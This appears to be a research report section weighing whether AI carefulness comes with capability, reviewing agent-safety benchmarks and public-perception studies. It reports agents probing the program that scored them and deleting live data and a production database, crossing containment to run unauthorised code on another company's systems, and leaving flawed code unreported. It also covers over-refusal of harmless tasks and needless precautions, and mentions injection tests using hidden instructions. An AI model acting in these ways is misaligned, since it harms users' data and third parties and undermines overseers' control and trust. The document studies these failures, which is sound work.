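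### Do people assume that intelligent machines are moral?

Myers and Everett mainly study what the public believes. They ran nine studies with 3,895 people, mostly British, and preregistered them, committing to the hypotheses and main analyses in advance. In the five main studies, participants read about an imaginary AI called OmegaAI or an imaginary man called Tom. In some versions, experts had rated the character's intelligence as either extremely high or very low. In others, a breakthrough suddenly made OmegaAI or Tom far more intelligent.

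Participants consistently expected the more intelligent agent to be more moral, although the descriptions of intelligence didn't mention morality. This could have been reasonable if participants meant only that an intelligent agent understands moral rules better, so Myers and Everett asked separately about moral competence (such as knowing the rules and predicting which actions would turn out badly) and moral motivation (such as wanting to help others and avoid harm). They also defined intelligence narrowly, as the ability to achieve whatever goals the agent has.

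In the study that compared high and low intelligence, participants expected the more intelligent agent to be more competent and, to a lesser extent, to have better intentions. The difference in intelligence accounted for about 50% of the variance in ratings of competence and 16% in ratings of motivation. In the study in which intelligence suddenly increased, expected motivation rose more for OmegaAI than for Tom. The average change for OmegaAI was 1.07 times the standard deviation of the changes, compared with 0.56 times for Tom. However, another group that directly rated how much the agent would change expected similar increases for both.

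Participants also trusted the more intelligent AI more. Greater intelligence made the AI seem slightly less dangerous in one of the main studies, more dangerous in another, and neither in two others. Myers and Everett suggest that people see an intelligent AI as better able to do harm but less inclined to.

Participants in the studies judged an imaginary system, so the results don't show how people treat a real one. The studies also measured morality, which is broader than carefulness. Both include wanting to avoid harm, but none of the questions were about whether OmegaAI would check its work. Some participants may have assumed that its developers had made it safe, though the descriptions attributed the sudden change only to a breakthrough in intelligence.

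These results can't show whether the by-product view is true, but they suggest that many people will find a similar idea natural without any evidence about how developers train AI. Edward Thorndike made the same kind of assumption about people. Myers and Everett worry that such a belief could undermine itself, because if the public credits intelligence for good behaviour that safety training produced, people may stop demanding that training.

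## What do tests of AI models show about care and capability?

If carefulness is a by-product of capability, more capable AI agents should do less damage than weaker ones. Researchers can test this by giving different models the same tasks and recording what they do. They can also change a model's instructions or training and see whether its carefulness and capability change together, which is much harder to do with people.

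### Planning on long tasks

*LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on 570 computer tasks with simulated tools. In some tasks the user means no harm, but the instruction is vague or leaves out something important. For example, a user asks the model to book theatre seats for "the product leads" with "the card we used last time", but nobody has said who the leads are and the account has three saved cards. The model passes if it takes suitable precautions or stops to ask. In the other tasks someone tries to mislead the model, for instance by hiding instructions in a file, and it passes only if it refuses or stops before doing harm.

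Another language model judged every step. Its verdicts matched those of two human judges in 202 of the 210 records on which the humans agreed. The table shows how often each agent stayed safe throughout.

| Model | User means no harm (all cases) | User means no harm (vague instructions only) | Someone misleads the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38% | 15% | 31% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 26% | 82% |
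| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 1% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 16% | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 3% | 39% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 35% | 3% | 69% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 59% | 6% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 24% | 12% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27% | 4% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 1% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8% | 4% | 4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 10% | 3% | 4% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that capability, measured by how well a model follows instructions, is positively correlated with safety. The by-product view predicts this correlation. But newer versions improved most at resisting people who tried to mislead them, a skill developers deliberately train. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the safe rate rose by 51 points on tasks that tested this skill and by 12 points on tasks where the user meant no harm. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4 Sonnet, the increases were about 30 and 4 points.

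The tasks with vague instructions come closest to testing carefulness, because the agent has to notice that it is guessing and check before it acts. On average, the 13 models acted safely in only 7% of these tasks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which had the best overall record, acted safely in 4 of 68 cases.

The Llama and Qwen pairs are the cleanest comparison, because the models in each pair share a developer and generation but differ in size. Averaged over types of work, the safe rate was 3.3% for the smaller Llama and 4.7% for the larger, and 5.2% for the smaller Qwen and 6.1% for the larger. The larger models were therefore barely safer, although all four did so badly that the test may have been too hard to show a difference.

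The scoring also lowers the safety scores of unreliable models. A task counts as unsafe if the agent breaks down after an unsafe step, but is left out if the agent breaks down without taking one. Suppose two agents each act unsafely on half of 100 tasks, and one of them also breaks down near the end of 40 tasks, 20 safe and 20 unsafe. The reliable agent scores 50%. For the other, all 50 unsafe tasks count but only 30 of the 50 safe ones do, so it scores 38%. Some of the correlation between capability and safety may come from this rule.

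Scores for individual risks are also rough. When Chen and colleagues reran ten selected cases of each of four kinds, Claude 4.5 Sonnet was safe in 60% of those with vague instructions, compared with 6% in the main test, and in 20% of those with instructions designed to override its rules, compared with 94%. The choice of cases is unlikely to explain differences that large.

### Refusing harmful requests

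A model can also look safe because it refuses a lot of work. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 375 harmful tasks, many disguised as legitimate projects, and 60 harmless ones. It found no simple relationship between capability and safety. Some smaller models also refused many of the harmless tasks, which made them less useful. When the researchers told the models which tool to use at each step, GPT-5-Mini refused 35% of the harmless tasks and GPT-5 refused 18%.

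Refusal rates mix two qualities that we can separate with a method from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty. First convert each refusal rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Then:

discernment = converted rate for harmful tasks − converted rate for harmless tasks

readiness to refuse = average of the two converted rates

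A model that refuses at random has a discernment of zero, however often it refuses. The table shows the formulas applied to the results from the more realistic test, in which agents chose their own tools.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Discernment | Readiness to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78% | 8% | 2.2 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 76% | 10% | 2.0 | −0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 2% | 1.9 | −1.2 |
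| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% | 15% | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 27% | 2% | 1.5 | −1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16% | 19% | −0.1 | −0.9 |

In each family, the larger model was better at distinguishing harmful tasks from harmless ones but no more inclined to refuse, and the larger Gemini was much less inclined to. This resembles the finding that people with higher IQs extract evidence faster but don't demand more of it before they decide. With only 60 harmless tasks, the small difference between the GPT-5 models could easily be due to chance.

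Training can matter a lot even when model size stays the same. Qwen3-235B-Instruct, a second large Qwen model, refused 74% of the harmful tasks and none of the harmless ones, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking refused only 27% of the harmful ones. These were the two most capable models in the study. Ma and colleagues suggest that training the Thinking version to plan complex tasks may have weakened its earlier safety training.

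Refusing a criminal's request is also different from taking care over an honest one. Stopping partway through a harmful task is closer to carefulness, because the agent has to notice the danger as it works. About 75% of GPT-5's refusals came after it had started the task, compared with 3% for Qwen3-235B-Instruct. GPT-5 carried out 14% of the harmful steps in the average task and GPT-5-Mini 13%, so the larger model had no advantage on this measure. Ma and colleagues warn that agents can seem safer on complex tasks simply because they fail to plan them, and the failure looks like a refusal.

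The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3 32B, and in both GPT-5 came first and Qwen3 32B last. Much of the difference comes from the other models each study included. Chen and colleagues included several newer models with strong safety training and several small ones that did poorly on every risk, which favours a positive correlation. Ma and colleagues included two Qwen models of equal size with very different refusal rates, which weakens the correlation.

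### Harm by agents that can do the job

An agent that can't finish a task may avoid harm by accident. Suppose a weak agent succeeds in installing a software package 40% of the time and never notices when the package is malicious, while a strong agent succeeds 95% of the time but avoids half of the malicious packages. When given malicious packages, the weak agent causes harm in 40% of attempts and the strong one in about 48%. A simple count of harm would make the weak agent look safer, although it takes no precautions.

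*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by pairing each of 212 risky programming tasks with a harmless twin. In one kind of task, an agent must install a package that secretly sends passwords to an outside server. The twin requires similar work without the trap. If an agent fails the twin, its result on the risky version doesn't count towards its safety score. The researchers check the test environment itself for harm, such as whether the passwords reached the server, so the result doesn't depend on another model's judgement.

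Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, completed 92.0% of the harmless versions of the tasks but caused harm on 20.9% of the risky versions that counted. Feng and colleagues also found marked differences in safety between similarly competent agents, which would be unexpected if carefulness were strictly a by-product of capability.

In tests, AI agents sometimes explicitly recognised a risk and still took the harmful action. So even if Steven Pinker is right that an intelligent system will understand what people want, the system may still act carelessly.

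The 20.9% comes from tasks that all contained a trap, so it isn't an accident rate for ordinary work. In some tasks, the user explicitly asked for a prohibited action. The researchers also adjusted most tasks until a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, fell for the trap and completed the twin, which selected for traps known to catch at least one competent agent. The comparison between equally competent agents is more informative than the rate.

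Feng and colleagues tested 11 models with five harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its work. Changing the harness affected the safety of stronger models more than that of weaker ones, which remained vulnerable with all five. An agent's carefulness therefore depends partly on its harness, so a model's score with one harness may not apply in a product that uses a different one.

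Task success is an incomplete measure because a system can look repaired even when the agent took an unnecessary risk to fix it. *InfraBench* (2026) reports on agents that fix faults in computer infrastructure. A review of action logs from 515 trials flagged 27 risky actions, of which 22 were attempts to probe the program that scored the agents. Three others were destructive file operations, including deleting live data from one copy of a database and wiping a machine to make it rejoin its network. These cases resemble the earlier example of deleting customer records after a move to a new server. Three may be an undercount, since the review kept only confirmed findings.

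### Why correlations across models are weak evidence

In 2024, before agents were common, Ren and colleagues argued that gains on many safety benchmarks came from greater general capability rather than separate progress on safety. They called presenting such gains as safety progress "safetywashing". The correlation between capability and safety scores is limited evidence that care is a by-product of capability, because many of the benchmarks consisted of questions. A more knowledgeable model will answer more questions correctly, including questions about ethics or common misconceptions, but it won't necessarily make a backup before deleting a file.

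In newer tests of behaviour, more capable models can be less careful. Ma and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B-Thinking, one of the two most capable models they tested, refused 27% of the harmful tasks, while the less capable Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 58%.

Two models can't establish a trend, and even the 13 in LPS-Bench provide less evidence than 13 unrelated people would. They came from only six families, and models in the same family share much of their training data and methods, so a second Llama model adds little independent information. About 71% of the variance in the models' overall safe rates is between families, compared with the 42% we would expect if family made no difference. Different developers also train on overlapping collections of web text, so the families aren't fully independent either.

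Suppose a researcher finds a correlation of .60 between capability and safety across 13 models. If the models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about .07 to .87. If they provided only as much information as six independent models, it would run from about −.41 to .95, so the true correlation could be zero or negative.

Testing more models would narrow the interval but would not show what caused the correlation, because leading developers work on capability and safety at the same time. Richer developers can also afford more of both, so combining them with poorer ones could produce a correlation, just as combining children of different ages can.

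A negative correlation would be equally hard to interpret, because a stronger model may have more opportunities to do damage in a test. For example, an agent that can't break into a server will never do so without permission, even if it has little restraint.

Comparing models within one family avoids some of these problems. Ideally, such comparisons would use several sizes of model with identical safety training, or several kinds of safety training on the same model. The Llama and Qwen pairs come close to the first design, and the two large Qwen models come close to the second. Both comparisons suggest that training matters more for safety than size does, but they involve few models, and the developers did not design them as controlled experiments.

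### Telling a model to be careless

Instructions can change a model's behaviour without changing its training. Fitz and colleagues told models to answer as people with particular personalities, then tested their safety and general knowledge. When three models were told to be extremely low in conscientiousness, their scores on the safety tests fell by 20 to 40 percentage points, and their general knowledge scores also fell substantially.

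The drop in both safety and general knowledge scores is evidence for a link between carefulness and performance, since a careless person also makes mistakes in a quiz. But the table shows that other personalities changed the safety scores and barely changed the general knowledge scores.

| Instruction and model | Change in safety score | Change in general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreeable, careless and neurotic, GPT-4.1 | −26.4 points (everyday ethics) | drop of less than 3 points |
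| Disagreeable, careless and neurotic, Llama 3 70B | −22.0 points (everyday ethics) | drop of less than 3 points |
| Neither high nor low in agreeableness, Llama 4 | +9.2 points (truthfulness) | −0.9 points |

High extraversion also reduced truthfulness scores by 4.6 to 9.4 points but had little effect on general knowledge. Fitz and colleagues conclude that safety is largely independent of capability, except in the extreme case of low conscientiousness. This exception is important here because this report is about conscientiousness.

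Role-play explains much of the result. The instruction for low conscientiousness described someone careless and lazy, but also "extremely unsure" and "extremely impractical". A model that plays this character well should give wrong answers, even if it could give correct ones. The combined personality in the table was also low in conscientiousness, yet the models kept almost all of their general knowledge. They may have played it as a hostile character, who might well know a lot, rather than an incompetent one.

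Random guessing alone could also produce a large fall in a safety score. Suppose a model gets 90% of two-option ethics questions right, then starts choosing at random on half of them. It will score .5 × 90% + .5 × 50%, or 70%. The score has dropped by 20 points although the model's knowledge of ethics hasn't changed, and the drop doesn't show that the model would behave badly outside the test.

One of the safety tests is especially hard to interpret. It measures how much a model knows about biological, chemical and cyber attacks, so a lower score would normally mean less dangerous knowledge. Fitz and colleagues count lower accuracy on this test among the harmful effects of low conscientiousness, but the lower accuracy could equally be another sign that the model was answering badly.

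The experiment is relevant even though it involves role-play, because the same model can give careful answers under one instruction and careless ones under another. Capability alone therefore doesn't determine its behaviour. Fitz and colleagues suggest that more capable models may respond more strongly to personality instructions because they are better actors. If so, greater capability could make a model more careless when told to be careless, as well as more careful when told to be careful. The experiment can't show how careful a capable model will be without personality instructions.

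Telling models to be conscientious had less effect than telling them to be careless. On questions about moral duties, the instruction to be highly conscientious raised GPT-4.1's score by 3.5 points and Llama 3 70B's by 6.9, but slightly lowered Llama 4's. In LPS-Bench, Chen and colleagues told agents to look out for ambiguity and ask for confirmation before high-stakes actions. The gains were limited and varied between models. Agents still had trouble recognizing when they needed to ask, which takes skill as well as habit.

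### Training agents to protect data

Developers have tried to train one form of carefulness directly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report on a programming agent, explains that instructions such as "clean the folder" can lead an agent to delete important files. OpenAI had noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found changes a user had made during the task. For example, an agent might undo the user's edits to restore the earlier version.

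During training, OpenAI had a simulated user make conflicting edits and rewarded the model for leaving them in place. It also added instructions to the Codex program for the model to sort out conflicting edits with the user before continuing. To check the effect, it built a new test of whether the model preserves a user's changes and avoids destructive actions. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that scores for avoiding destructive actions rose from 66% to 76% to 88%.

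The last step halves the failure rate, from 24% to 12%. If an agent met ten situations as risky as those in the test, and its failures were independent, its chance of getting through all ten without a destructive action would rise from 6% to 28%. Even with this improvement, it would probably take at least one destructive action.

The training probably helped, because OpenAI rewarded the behaviour that the test measures. But the scores can't show how much of the gain came from the training rather than the added instructions or other differences between the models. To find out, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without the simulated user, then test both versions under the same instructions.

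Capability alone is a weaker explanation. If the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, scored 76%, its successor made half as many destructive mistakes but performed about the same on professional cybersecurity challenges and only slightly better on a test of exploiting web applications (90% against 87%). However, OpenAI also describes the new model as its most capable programming agent, so general programming ability may have contributed.

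OpenAI's models were already capable enough to sell as programming agents, but their ordinary training had not taught them to leave a user's edits alone. If carefulness is a separate disposition from capability, we would expect gaps like this wherever a mistake doesn't reduce the training score. OpenAI closed part of the gap by changing what it rewarded.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for programming agents, includes a rubric for excessive actions. On one item, an agent gets 4 points if it carries out no destructive operations except those the user has explicitly authorised, and 0 if it causes data loss. Other items cover whether it changes only what it needs to, respects the user's prohibitions and leaves work that is easy to undo. Training with such scores would reward care even when the finished program worked equally well without it.

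A test that rewarded every precaution would favour agents that waste time on steps that make no one safer, such as asking for permission before each edit or backing up a file that already has three copies. *ParanoiaEval* (2026) treats such behaviour as an error. It borrows four responses to a risk from risk management: avoid it, transfer it to someone else, reduce it or accept it. A precaution is unnecessary if it goes beyond the response that the available evidence supports. On this definition, a careful agent sometimes does nothing about a small risk, so the number of checks it makes would be a poor measure of its carefulness.

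Anthropic's results suggest that a developer can reduce recklessness and excessive caution at the same time. Anthropic says in its safety report on Claude Opus 4.8 that the model had substantially lower rates of both reckless or destructive actions and excessive refusals than Opus 4.7. It was also much less likely than earlier models to leave flawed code unreported. We would expect more excessive refusals if the model had only become more hesitant, so these results suggest better judgement about when caution is needed. That could come from greater capability, more precise safety training or both.

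The improvement did not continue steadily, as Anthropic rated the behaviour of a later model, Mythos 5, about level with that of Opus 4.8 and slightly behind that of the earlier Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. These are Anthropic's assessments of its own models, but the independent test by Feng and colleagues also shows that Opus 4.8 could do the work in most tasks and still cause harm in about a fifth.

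### Do models behave as they describe themselves?

Most of the human evidence comes from questionnaires, and researchers can give similar ones to language models. In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) asked 22 models to rate themselves from 0 to 100 on 464 pairs of opposite traits, such as "brave" and "careful". In their comparison of eight models from different developers, most rated themselves closer to "careful", though Grok 4 rated itself as relatively brave.

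Some models described themselves more coherently than others. Prama and colleagues predicted each self-rating from the model's other self-ratings, based on how traits go together in people's ratings of 2,000 fictional characters. The predictions correlated with the actual ratings at .76 to .87 in the 12 models they class as closed-source, but at no more than .49 in the ten open-source ones. For Qwen3-32B the correlation was −.03, so its self-ratings barely fit together as a recognisable character.

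A model's description of itself can be coherent and still be wrong. Developers publish documents saying that their models should be careful and obedient, then train the models to act and speak that way. Prama and colleagues therefore treat the self-ratings as another product of that training rather than a neutral measurement.

Feng and colleagues contrast the self-ratings with reported failures. In April 2026, the founder of the company PocketOS said that a programming agent running on a Claude model had deleted its entire production database in nine seconds. The agent had instructions never to run destructive commands unless the user explicitly asked. Feng and colleagues also describe a July 2026 incident in which agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests crossed the boundaries meant to contain them and ran unauthorised code on the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that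 hosts AI models.

Incidents like these are good evidence that an agent can be highly skilled without being reliably restrained. They are weak evidence of how common the problem is, because successful precautions are rarely reported and nobody knows how many similar tasks ended safely. An agent that was careful in 99,999 out of 100,000 sessions would still cause ten disasters in a million sessions. The PocketOS case therefore can't show that a model's description of itself as careful is generally false.

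*The Personality Illusion* (2025) tests more directly whether models behave as they describe themselves. It compares models' self-reported Big Five traits and self-regulation with their performance on tasks inspired by real situations. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with 50% expected by chance.

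Twenty-four per cent is more than the 5% that chance alone would usually produce, so the self-reports weren't pure noise. But a model's description of itself as more self-controlled would barely help predict whether it would show more self-control or less. Self-descriptions were close to useless for predicting how the models in this study would behave, whereas conscientiousness questionnaires modestly predict how people will work.
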